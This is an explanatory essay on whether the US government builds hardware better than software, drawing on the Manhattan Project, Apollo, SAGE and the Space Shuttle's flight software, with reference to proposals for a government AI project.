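# State capacity for large software projects compared with hardware programmes

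## The claim that governments build hardware better than software

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, which for technology means getting a complex system built and working. The record of the United States looks uneven. It made an atomic bomb in the 1940s, landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969 and put the GPS satellites into orbit. But when it opened HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, in 2013, most people who tried to use it in the first days could not. Many commentators have concluded from contrasts like this that governments can build hardware but not software.

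The claim now matters in the debate over artificial intelligence, where American officials already cite hardware programmes as a precedent. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Rebecca Gibbons, 2026) notes that a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that an energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to the state owning part of the AI companies. If governments do build hardware better than software, whether such a venture could work depends partly on whether AI development is more like the Apollo programme or a government website.

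### The argument

The complaint dates back at least to Apollo, whose critics asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not cure the common cold, end urban poverty or fix the traffic, according to an essay in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. None of these was a software problem, but unlike a Moon landing, they had no solution that anyone could define exactly in advance or confirm on a given day.

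Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that a government that tried to build a model would end up with a failure like HealthCare.gov, because a model is software. On this view, engineers can write down in advance what a rocket or a bomb has to do, and states are good at concentrating money and authority on goals of that kind. Software changes as people use it, so its builders need skilled engineers on hand and freedom to revise the plan, and public hiring and purchasing rules allow little of either.

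TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises a column by the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that top-down control produced the atomic bomb but private firms produced the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more dominant. He also argues that governments have failed to scale advanced software and would struggle to hire researchers who command tens of millions of dollars. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), predicting that a government AI would be obsolete before anyone finished it. He points out that HealthCare.gov failed at launch after years of preparation.

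Much of Nighohossian's article, though, is about hardware. He expects politicians to fight over where the data centres go and to require union labour and American-made equipment, as he says they did with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidising chip factories. If he is right, these are reasons to doubt that the government could build the data centres, and they don't support the claim that it builds hardware better than software.

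AI development combines features of hardware and software projects. A training run, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts a model's parameters on data, needs a data centre, a power supply and a great many processors, and assembling those is a construction job. The product is a file of numbers, which its owner can copy at almost no cost and which people use in ways that nobody specified beforehand. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood ridiculed the comparison with "a generic web service like healthcare.gov", because AI takes specialised expertise that general IT work does not. His objection was aimed at a proposal for public AI, but it also weakens an argument made by some other opponents of public AI, because if the two jobs are that different, a botched website is poor evidence of how a government would handle AI.

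Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, makes a better argument for grouping AI with websites in her testimony to a Senate committee, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*. She argues that American agencies buy software as a finished product, as they would pens or cars, and that this suits AI even less than it suited earlier software. A system developed on one hospital's patient data can perform very differently in another hospital, so somebody has to keep testing it. Pahlka overstates the point when she says that AI systems are learning all the time, since most models keep the same parameters from one release to the next, but they need repeated testing anyway. She thinks agencies lack the ability to do this because the government built its expertise in the wrong field, not because they are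 inherently incapable. Federal officials have mastered procurement rules that look as arcane to an outsider as the inside of an AI model.

### Terms

A hardware programme is a government effort whose main product is a physical system, such as a rocket, satellite, aircraft or bomb, even if that system runs software. Apollo was one, although its spacecraft carried a computer.

Before signing a contract, officials usually write down the system's requirements, meaning what it must do. In federal software contracts, this list can be very long. Mark Lerner's *Government tech projects fail by default*, published by the Belfer Center, describes requests for bids that run to hundreds of pages, written by contracting officers who know the purchasing regulations thoroughly but very little about software development.

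Requirements-first development, often called waterfall, means specifying the whole system and then designing, building and testing it in sequence. The US Social Security Administration used this approach to replace its telephone systems. According to the Niskanen Center's *How to save a billion dollars*, programme managers and contracting specialists wrote the requirements with input from staff but no user feedback, and with a ten-year planning horizon. Verizon won the contract. The design the agency was buying was already a generation behind the best systems of the same type, and the agency's own requirements had encouraged it. The agency did not realise the design was outdated because it had no telecoms experts of its own.

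In iterative development, often called agile, a team builds a small working version, gives it to users and revises it in short cycles. ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that grew into the internet, developed in roughly this way before the label existed. It began with four nodes in 1969 and had around 30 sites by 1972. Its backers had justified it as a way to log in to distant computers, but users turned out to want email, and the network changed to suit them.

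The type of contract determines who pays when the estimate is wrong. Suppose a firm expects a job to cost $100 million, but it costs $130 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the firm's allowed costs and adds a fee, so the government bears most or all of the extra $30 million. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum, say $110 million, whatever the work costs, so the firm loses $20 million. The fixed price protects the taxpayer only if both sides know at signing what the firm must deliver, which is one reason officials like long lists of requirements.

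Pahlka gives an extreme example of this habit. Jez Humble, an engineer in the federal technology team 18F, wanted to buy cloud computing, which customers rent as they need it. The contracting officer could not proceed without a quantity, and after more than two hours he explained why: "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags."

The government uses an acceptance test to decide whether to take delivery. Officials can test a delivery of sandbags by counting them, but to test a benefits system they might enter sample claims and check the resulting payments. In federal software projects, this testing usually happens in a short phase at the end, after the contractor has written the software and shortly before most of its team leaves.

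### What "the government built it" means

A government can play five roles in a technical project. It can pay for the work. It can direct the work by choosing the goal and deadline and deciding what to give up when they conflict. It can act as the systems integrator, the body responsible for making the parts work together. It can build, with its own employees designing components or writing code. And it can operate the finished system.

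Few governments have filled all five roles in one project. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that companies were integral to enriching the uranium for the bomb and building the lunar module, while the government planned, scheduled and coordinated. American space policy has since come to rely more on companies. Under the traditional development contract, a company made equipment to the government's specification. Since the Obama administration, the government has increasingly bought the use of rockets that companies developed privately, according to Communications of the ACM. The public still pays, but the company directs the rocket's development, assembles it and flies it.

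Software has followed much the same division of labour. Federal agencies contract out development far more often than they do it in-house, as Lerner's Belfer Center post observes, and contractors wrote most of HealthCare.gov. Private firms therefore did a large share of the building in both the successes and the failures, which contradicts the popular picture of civil servants who can build hardware but not software. Any real difference between the two more likely lies in how well officials directed the work and integrated the parts, and in whether they had engineers who could judge what the contractors delivered. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* makes the related point that the government both initiated the bomb project and understood its science, whereas private companies took the initiative with AI.

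Proposals for a state role in AI also differ in which jobs they give the state. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, foresees a national effort in which the AI companies might have the kind of relationship with the Pentagon that Boeing or Lockheed Martin has now. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, wants publicly funded models but sees no need for public chip factories or cloud data centres. A minority shareholding, which Adam Thierer counts as "soft" nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, need not involve the state in any of the five roles, but Thierer doubts that it would stay that way. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable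 plant, which falls under the directing role.

### Three ways the comparison can mislead

People tend to remember the government hardware programmes that succeeded and the software projects that failed. In March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing, President Kennedy cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft on which the government had spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion. Few people now cite it as evidence about state capacity. Constellation, which President George W. Bush began in 2004 to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020, is hardly better known, though a review after five years found it too underfunded, over budget and late to save. A government website, by contrast, makes headlines when it collapses but attracts no notice when it works. Nighohossian himself grants that the government is good at sending out Social Security cheques. He counts this as administration,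 but government computer systems calculate and issue those payments.

The comparison also mixes two periods of American government, because the famous hardware dates from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s and the famous software failures came decades later. Apollo had large congressional majorities behind it and a rival superpower to compete with. Later presidents ordered new space missions without committing anything like the same funds. Rules have also piled up. Pahlka, who worked on California's unemployment insurance during the pandemic, found close to 10,000 pages of regulations governing a programme that dates from 1935. Constellation, a hardware programme from the later period, failed, while ARPANET, an earlier project whose value lay largely in its software, succeeded on less than a thousandth of Apollo's funding. Two cases are too few to settle the question, but both fit an explanation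 based on period better than one based on the kind of system.

Hardware and software projects are also hard to tell apart. Apollo's guidance code had to work the first time, and it did, but Apollo is usually classed as a rocket programme. Today's reusable boosters also rely on computers to steer themselves back to Earth. Sorting projects by their main product is convenient, but it can count good software as a hardware success and bad software as a hardware delay, such as a late aircraft. Hardware decisions can also contribute to what is recorded as a software failure. The Social Security telephone project looks like an IT failure, but part of the trouble was that nobody questioned whether the agency needed custom equipment on its own premises.

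### The choice of cases

To avoid these errors, a fair test must compare the Manhattan Project and Apollo, on which the claim rests, with large government software systems that worked. SAGE, a computerised air-defence network, dates from the 1950s, so including it removes the difference in period. The Space Shuttle's flight software came later. The programs that simulate nuclear explosions are also useful because the government's own laboratories wrote them.

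Comparisons within a single programme or agency hold more things constant. For GPS and the F-35 fighter, the same department paid for both the hardware and the software meant for it. The FBI tried three ways of building one case file system. HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, both recovered after failed starts, so one can ask what changed while the task stayed much the same. The cases closest to the question about AI are governments' own attempts to build it, from Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s to Apertus, a Swiss public language model of 2025, although none had a budget like those of today's leading companies.

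These few prominent cases are not a random sample. They can refute the claim that governments never succeed at large software projects, and they can help distinguish between explanations. Only records of many software and hardware projects can show how often each kind goes wrong.

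## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: what the government did itself

In both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the government paid for and directed the work and acted as systems integrator, while companies and universities did most of the designing and building. In the Manhattan Project, these contractors also ran the finished plants.

### The Army and its contractors

Scientists ran the American bomb effort until 1942, when it began to shift from research to construction. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over most of the work. From then on, scientists played a supporting role in a construction enterprise, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a history written for the Department of Energy.

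The Army's first months went badly. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, knew nothing of nuclear physics and put off buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. In September 1942 the Army gave command to Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. Since the Army had stalled on this work only a few weeks earlier, Army control alone can't explain the speed that followed.

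Groves hired companies to do what they already did well. Stone & Webster designed and built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Westinghouse and others made the equipment, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran it. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley supplied the experimental data. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state.

DuPont had not wanted the job, and told Groves that producing plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. It also still resented accusations of profiteering in the First World War, so it agreed to a cost-plus contract that paid its actual costs and a fee of one dollar, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards. A fixed price would have made little sense, because nobody had yet produced a chain reaction when Groves first approached the company.

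The government also had people who could argue with its contractors. DuPont's engineers at first wanted to cool the plutonium reactors with helium. A government-funded laboratory at the University of Chicago proposed water instead. DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt distrusted the idea but eventually concluded that the laboratory's design was better than his company's.

Some of the scientists also wrongly complained that DuPont was too cautious in giving the Hanford piles many more fuel tubes than the design needed. When the first pile started up in September 1944, its power began to fall within hours, and by the next evening it had stopped. The reaction was producing xenon, which absorbed the neutrons needed to sustain it. The spare tubes let the operators add enough uranium to overcome the effect. If the scientists had prevailed, the plutonium might have come too late for the war.

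### Buying time with money

A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. In May 1942 a committee of scientists reviewed four ways of producing one or the other. Three separated the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones, by forcing a gas through a porous barrier, by bending a beam of atoms with magnets, or by spinning the gas in a centrifuge. The fourth was to make plutonium in a nuclear reactor. The committee could not identify the most promising method, so it recommended pursuing all four.

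In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and decided to take the other methods straight to full-sized plants, skipping the pilot-plant stage that was normal in industry. Groves thought time was worth more than money and that even a wrong decision was better than none.

This caused problems at the electromagnetic plant. Its builders broke ground in February 1943, a month before the design was final. Copper was scarce, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. When the first unit started up that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and dirt in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut it down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

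The gaseous diffusion plant was in deeper trouble. Contractors were constructing a building half a mile long before anyone could make a good enough barrier for it. In 1944 Groves also took up thermal diffusion, a Navy method that Bush had earlier judged too slow to help. He gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in the Navy's own plant. The gaseous diffusion plant's power station supplied the steam.

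None of the uranium enrichment methods worked well enough alone, so by early 1945 engineers at Oak Ridge were combining them, feeding slightly enriched uranium from the two diffusion plants into the electromagnetic one. The project had pursued the methods in parallel in case some failed, and nobody had planned in 1942 to make them stages of a single production line.

More money could speed up the work because physicists had already divided the problem into parts. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asks when AI research might reach the same point. It argues that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on. By 1942 the government could assign enrichment, metallurgy and weapon design to separate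 groups working at the same time.

### Los Alamos

Scientists designed the weapons at Los Alamos, in New Mexico. It became the model for the contractor-operated laboratory, which the government owns and funds but a university or company runs. The Army bought the site, built the town and provided security. The University of California contracted to supply staff and materials, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the scientific work.

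This division came out of a recruitment problem. Groves had intended to commission the scientists as officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected that research should not be run through a military chain of command. Groves and James Conant, Bush's deputy, then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian at least through 1943. Bacher joined on the understanding that he would resign as soon as it became military, which it never did. The arrangement let the government employ people who would not have joined the Army, and Oppenheimer recruited from universities across the country.

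It also let the laboratory change course. Its first design for a plutonium bomb was a gun that fired one piece of the metal into another. In the summer of 1944, tests on plutonium from a small pile at Oak Ridge confirmed that the material contained an isotope, plutonium-240, that would make the two pieces melt before they met. The project had otherwise skipped pilot plants, but DuPont had argued for keeping this one. Without it, the laboratory might have learned of the problem only when Hanford's plutonium arrived the following February.

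In July 1944 Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives crush the plutonium from all sides. Until late 1943 a handful of people had worked on implosion as a low priority. The university's contract was for people and supplies, and no written specification required the scientists to build the gun. A company contracted to deliver a plutonium gun would have had to renegotiate first. The same kind of laboratory later wrote much of the government's software for simulating nuclear weapons.

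The laboratory tested the implosion bomb in the desert on 16 July 1945. Its staff trusted the simpler gun-type uranium bomb enough to send it into combat without a full test.

### The cost of the bomb

Los Alamos employed very little of the Manhattan Project's workforce, although it dominates popular accounts. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used an official personnel history to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. At most a couple of thousand of those workers were at Los Alamos. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, largely because so many people left. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 per cent a month.

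The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress. In its peak year, the project accounted for about 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP.

An early estimate put the Manhattan Project's cost for 1942 to 1944 at about $148 million. Monthly figures from an official history, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article, add up to about $1.3 billion for those years, almost nine times as much. President Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942 based on a report that itemised about $500 million. Cost overruns are usually measured against the estimate on which a project was approved, and by that measure the project overran by roughly 340 per cent. People remember it as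 a success because the bombs worked and were ready before the war ended.

Few people were in a position to object to the cost. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" while remaining uninformed about it. Gosling regards the secrecy as an unexpected advantage because it let Groves make decisions without the usual peacetime politics. But it also caused maddening delays at Los Alamos, which had to buy supplies through a system designed to conceal the laboratory's existence.

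### How NASA managed Apollo

Apollo was a public programme, which is one reason Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer it as a model for AI. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. NASA then had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience and had not decided whether to launch one large spacecraft or assemble several modules in orbit. Astronauts first landed on the Moon eight years later, and five more landings followed by the end of 1972.

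Stine uses a NASA figure of $19.4 billion for Apollo's cost from 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, calculated $25.8 billion for the same years from NASA's budget documents, according to Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, found no obvious explanation for the gap, though part of it may come from disagreement over which activities belonged to the programme. In 2025 dollars, Apollo cost about $290 billion up to the first landing, according to Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026).

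By Stine's figures, Apollo took about 2.2 per cent of federal spending at the peak in 1966. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4 per cent, but that figure is for NASA as a whole. About 400,000 people worked on the programme, most of them for contractors, and most of the money also went to companies. The Saturn V rocket alone cost $6.4 billion in the prices of the day.

NASA could supervise these companies because many of its engineers had built rockets. Wernher von Braun's team in Alabama had designed missiles for the Army, and it assembled the first Saturn stages in its own workshops before companies took over production. When a contractor reported that a weld was sound or a delay was unavoidable, NASA had people who had done the same work and could judge the claim.

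This team lacked experience of coordinating hundreds of firms to a deadline, so NASA borrowed methods from the military. George Mueller, who had worked on Air Force missiles, took charge of human spaceflight in 1963 and brought in General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Minuteman missile programme. They introduced systems management, under which no one could alter an agreed design until a board had considered how the change would affect cost, schedule and the neighbouring parts. Planners worked backwards from the landing date to find when each of thousands of subsystems had to be ready for testing, and therefore when it had to be ordered. They charted how tasks depended on one another using a method from the Navy's Polaris programme.

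Mueller also changed how NASA tested rockets. Von Braun's engineers preferred to fly a new first stage with dummy stages on top, then replace the dummies with live stages one at a time on later flights. Mueller insisted on "all-up" testing, in which every stage was live from the first launch. This required fewer rockets and saved months, but a failure would have been harder to trace and could have destroyed every stage at once. Testing each stage thoroughly on the ground made the risk tolerable. The first complete Saturn V flew successfully, without a crew, in November 1967.

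NASA accepted a fixed goal and date for Apollo without first building a prototype it could test. The Communications of the ACM essay therefore describes the programme as the exact opposite of Silicon Valley's iterative approach, but its own account of the missions shows that NASA worked towards the goal much more incrementally than this suggests. Astronauts practised meeting and docking in orbit on the earlier Gemini flights, Apollo 8 took a crew around the Moon and back, and the first landing came on Apollo 11. NASA also avoided novelty where it could, choosing the better-proven of two workable technologies even if it cost more.

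The deadline also did harm. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a test on the ground. A review blamed poor wiring, a flawed escape system and an atmosphere of pure oxygen in the cabin. NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months. Gene Kranz, a mission controller, told his staff that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and that none of them had called a halt, although they saw problems every day. Systems management had not prevented this, because it gave managers a procedure for approving changes but still relied on people to report problems.

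### Apollo's guidance software

NASA was slower to manage the software with the same care. Meyer Sign's *Day Five* recounts that the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the spacecraft's guidance computer and the electronics company Raytheon built it. *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Charles Stark Draper Laboratory), the laboratory's final report to NASA, classes it as a real-time control computer, which must respond to events as they happen. Each computer used about 5,000 simple chips, and Apollo's orders helped cut the price of a chip from about $1,000 to about $20.

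The programs that ran on the Apollo guidance computer had much less prestige than the computer itself. In *Some funny things happened on the way to the moon*, the man in charge of them at MIT remembers telling his wife that he was responsible for "Apollo Software", and she begged him not to tell their friends. He says that the laboratory began the work before the word "software" existed and struggled to find engineers. He told the story as a joke long afterwards, but it fits the way NASA planned the programme. In early schedules, NASA tracked the computer closely and treated its programs as a minor part of the guidance contract.

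That was a mistake, partly because of how the computer stored its programs. Factory workers wove them into the memory by hand, threading wires through magnetic cores for ones and around them for zeros. A finished program was almost impossible to corrupt, which suited a spacecraft. But the memory was small, and the programmers had to finish weeks before a flight so the factory could make it. A late change to the software required manufacturing new hardware.

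By 1966 the programs were running late and had outgrown the memory. NASA assigned Bill Tindall, an engineer in its flight operations division in Houston, to fix this. In meetings the programmers called Black Fridays, he and the MIT engineers reviewed the planned functions and removed those a crew could manage without. The laboratory meanwhile expanded its software staff into the hundreds, but the delays continued into 1967.

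Tindall's job was to work out how crews and controllers would fly each mission, not to write the programs, so he knew which functions the software needed, and he had the authority to drop the rest. NASA's *Bill Tindall Master Integrator of Gemini and Apollo* (2023) notes that two of the agency's best-known flight directors called his contribution key to the landing, and that the astronaut Dave Scott credited him with improving relations within the programme after the fire. Former colleagues tend to be generous in such tributes, but these agree that he got separate groups to settle how the mission would work, a role that nobody filled on the Social Security telephone project.

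The software's best-known test came during the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969. As the lunar module descended, the computer raised a series of alarms because it had more work than it could finish in time. A radar meant for the return to the command module was sending it large numbers of needless signals. The MIT programmers had designed the software to restart when overloaded, resume the essential jobs and drop the others, so it kept guiding the spacecraft. Controllers in Houston had seen a similar alarm in a rehearsal shortly before the flight and had wrongly called off the simulated landing. They had then listed which alarms a crew could safely ignore, and during the real landing they told the astronauts to continue.

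Apollo's software got too little attention at first, outgrew its limits and fell behind schedule, as software projects often do. The project recovered inside the same agency that was building the rockets, which counts against the idea that government organisations can manage only hardware. But the task was in some ways much easier than building a public website. The users were a small number of astronauts and controllers who trained on the system for months, and the laws of motion that the software relied on did not change between missions.

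### Why these problems could be solved

Both programmes had a single goal, a physical test of success, very high priority and a willingness to waste money to save time. Because all four conditions were present in both, it is impossible to tell from these two successes which of them mattered. Some failures help to separate their effects.

Federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s was also mostly about hardware. Stine puts its cost over 35 years at $118 billion, compared with $98 billion for Apollo, both in 2008 dollars, and says that observers generally consider it less successful. At its 1975–1980 peak, it received about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. But its managers had to pursue secure supplies, lower prices and a cleaner environment at once, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The technology also had to sell in a market, whereas the government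 was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support large projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices had fallen.

Constellation, the later attempt to return to the Moon, had almost the same goal as Apollo and an equally physical test of success, but far less funding, and it failed. A clear goal was therefore not enough without the money. The energy programme, which had funding similar to Apollo's but no clear goal, suggests that money alone was not enough either. Wartime also did not guarantee success. Germany had a head start in fission science and every reason to want a bomb, but according to Gosling its government never formed a coherent strategy, and it ended the war little nearer to a weapon than when it began.

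The effect of tolerating waste is harder to isolate. Pursuing parallel routes to uranium clearly helped, since the bomb needed several of them. But a project under less pressure might have built pilot plants first and avoided some of the breakdowns. Groves's approach was right if a few months mattered more than a few hundred million dollars, as he believed they did in 1943. Officials buying a benefits system can rarely justify spending that much to save a few months.

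In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson responded to the complaint of Apollo's critics by arguing that a Moon landing is an unusually well-defined problem. Everyone could agree on what would count as success, engineers broadly knew how to find the answers they lacked, and few people stood to lose if the project worked. With a problem like poor inner-city schooling, people disagree about what they want, no one knows reliably what works, and any serious change threatens somebody's interests. Better management or more research can help people learn what works, but will not settle disagreements about goals or conflicts of interest.

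Nelson's distinction is different from the one between hardware and software. Synthetic fuel was hardware, but the energy programme's aims were confused. The spacecraft's destination was clear to those working on Apollo, whose guidance programs were software.

In both programmes the goal stayed the same while people looked for a method that worked, though the methods were less certain at the time than they may seem in hindsight. In 1943 Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as earlier estimates had suggested, and a year later it had to give up one of its two designs.

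Politicians also kept Apollo's goal simple by leaving things out. NASA built special-purpose equipment to meet the date, which somewhat weakened the science and any longer-term plan for space, and scientists inside the agency resented this. Congress could stop paying for the landings once they were over, but an agency that pays pensions or unemployment benefit has to keep its system running while legislators keep changing the rules.

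## SAGE and the Space Shuttle: large government software that worked

Contractors wrote two of the largest programs of their time for the US government, which used both for decades. SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was an air-defence network of the 1950s whose computers tracked aircraft and guided fighters towards intruders. The Space Shuttle's flight software controlled the spacecraft on every mission from 1981 to 2011. Both show that a government can get large software built, although SAGE was finished only after the threat it was built to counter had begun to pass.

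### How SAGE worked

In September 1949 an American aircraft landed in Alaska with filter papers carrying so much radioactive debris that only an atomic explosion could explain it. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and the United States had no national system for stopping aircraft that might deliver one. The need for such a system led to the founding of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT ran with government money.

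Each sector of SAGE had several long-range radars, which sent their readings over dedicated telephone lines to a direction centre. A computer there combined the readings into one picture of the sky, displayed it to operators on screens and helped them guide interceptors to their targets. SAGE had 23 of these centres. Each computer had about 60,000 vacuum tubes, according to Dr. Dobb's *History of Computing #1*, and each centre had a second computer in case the first failed.

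Lincoln Laboratory integrated the system and led the first programming effort. IBM built the computers, and Burroughs, another computer maker, handled communications between sites. The System Development Corporation (SDC), a non-profit that grew out of the RAND Corporation, later took over the programming. The Air Force paid for and operated SAGE but left most of the technical judgement to a contractor-operated laboratory, as the Army had done at Los Alamos.

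The program was hard to write because its parts were closely connected. In business computing at the time, one group of programmers could pass data to another on magnetic tape and otherwise work separately. A control program might have 80 parts taking turns on one machine and sharing a thousand kinds of data, so a mistake in one part could disrupt many others. In *Production of Large Computer Programs*, a 1956 paper on the work at Lincoln Laboratory, Benington doubted that anyone could ever test such a program under all conditions.

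Herbert Benington later put the full set of SAGE programs at nearly half a million instructions. About a quarter of these were for air defence, and the team used the rest to write, test and document the system. The Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* gives about a million, perhaps because the two counts include different versions or supporting programs.

Few people could do this work, so the project had to train its own programmers. In the mid-1950s one in eight of the world's programmers worked on SAGE, according to Rozee's undergraduate thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital* (2015). By the mid-1960s thousands had helped to design, test, install or maintain SAGE.

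The museum puts the cost of SAGE at over $10 billion, or more than $70 billion in 2000 dollars. Dr. Dobb's reports that the true total is still classified and estimates it at $8–12 billion. On any of these figures SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, even allowing for inflation, but very little of the money went on software. Benington estimated that a program of 100,000 instructions would cost $5.5 million, or $55 an instruction. His estimate left out programmer training and years of later changes, but at that price a million instructions would have cost $55 million, about half of one per cent of the total. Most of the spending was therefore on hardware, although the radars and computers could not have guided fighters without the program.

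### Benington's process

Benington divided the production of a large program into nine phases. He estimated the labour for six of them, assuming a program of 100,000 instructions.

| Phase | What the team does | Engineer-years |
|---|---|---|
| Operational plan | Agrees broad requirements with the eventual users | Not estimated |
| Operational specifications | Defines exactly what the system must do, treating it as a black box | 30 |
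| Program specifications | Divides the program into parts and decides how they share the machine | 10 |
| Coding specifications | Defines the output of each part for any input | 30 |
| Coding | Writes the instructions | 10 |
| Parameter testing | Tests each part alone in a simulated environment | 20 |
| Assembly testing | Joins the parts and tests them on simulated, then live, data | 30 |
| Shakedown | Tests the complete program where it will operate | Not estimated |
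| Evaluation | Assesses the system in operation | Not estimated |

The team spent 10 of the 130 engineer-years writing the instructions and 50 testing them. Programmers had to show that their code met the specification, a stricter test than showing that it ran as written. The team began with simulated inputs because, with live radar data, nobody could be sure whether the program or the machine was at fault. It also kept a record of every successful test so that it could repeat the test after any later change.

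When a history journal reprinted the paper in 1983, Benington added a foreword attacking requirements-first development, even though the process he had described resembles it. He complained that government procurement documents treated software as though people made it the same way as "spacecraft or boots", and that many managers wanted complete specifications before anyone wrote code. He compared this to specifying a rocket engine before measuring how liquid hydrogen burns.

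Benington's 1956 paper left out an important step. Before starting on the full program, the laboratory had built an experimental version of 35,000 instructions, which performed the basic functions of air defence on an earlier computer. Twenty people understood it in detail, so the team already knew how a working air-defence program behaved when it wrote the specifications. The omission probably did little harm because the paper was so obscure. Barry Boehm, who directed software research at the engineering company TRW, told Benington in 1981 that he wished he had known of the paper sooner.

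Benington also thought the team should have worked more gradually. He wrote that its biggest mistake was to jump from the 35,000 instructions of the experimental version to more than 100,000 on a new and much more powerful machine. He would instead have moved the old program across almost unchanged, then tested and extended it, and he estimated that this would have halved the cost of the software. He was guessing 25 years later, but the estimate is more credible because he had every reason to defend the original plan.

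The first version was about a year late. An editor's note printed with the paper attributes the delay to a decision to build programming tools first. If so, the tools were probably worth the delay, since the programmers later installed dozens of major modifications at dozens of sites and were never more than several weeks late.

### Whether SAGE was useful

SAGE became fully operational in 1963. By then the main threat had shifted from bombers to ballistic missiles, which its interceptors could not stop. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* therefore calls the system's value questionable. Some sites nevertheless stayed in service until 1982.

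The programmers delivered what the Air Force asked for. It is much harder to judge whether SAGE was still worth having, partly because no Soviet bomber raid ever tested it. The Soviet Union still had bombers after 1963, so SAGE kept some purpose, but the government would probably not have begun so large a project for the threat that remained. Better programming could not have solved this, because SAGE's engineers were preparing for an opponent who could change weapons, while the goal of Apollo's engineers stayed the same.

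SAGE had one lasting benefit besides those it was bought for, which was that it trained people for later projects. Benington reckoned that a large data-processing project in the 1970s had a fairly good chance of employing at least one person who had learned the trade on SAGE.

### The Shuttle's flight software

The Space Shuttle was unstable during ascent and descent, so it needed constant correction. Its computers read the sensors, moved the control surfaces and fired the steering jets, often within fractions of a second. Four identical computers ran the same program and compared results every three or four milliseconds, so they could exclude one that failed. Because an error in the program could affect all four, a fifth computer carried a backup program from a different company.

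IBM wrote the Shuttle's primary software, Rockwell wrote the backup, and Rocketdyne wrote the software that controlled the main engines. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a review that NASA commissioned, gives about 400,000 lines of code for the primary program and 90,000 for the backup. The council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports that IBM used another 1.4 million lines to build and test the primary program.

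NASA wrote little of this code but controlled it closely. It kept the software contracts separate from the contract for the spacecraft, so the programmers answered to NASA directly. As on Apollo, a board had to approve every change. The agency also had its own computing centre in Houston. Mangieri, Garman and Vice recount that engineers developed and tested the flight software there from 1972 until the Shuttle retired in 2011.

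*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reports that the Shuttle software's detailed requirements filled 40,000 pages. The specification for adding GPS navigation ran to 2,500 pages for 6,366 lines of code, or about a page for every two or three lines.

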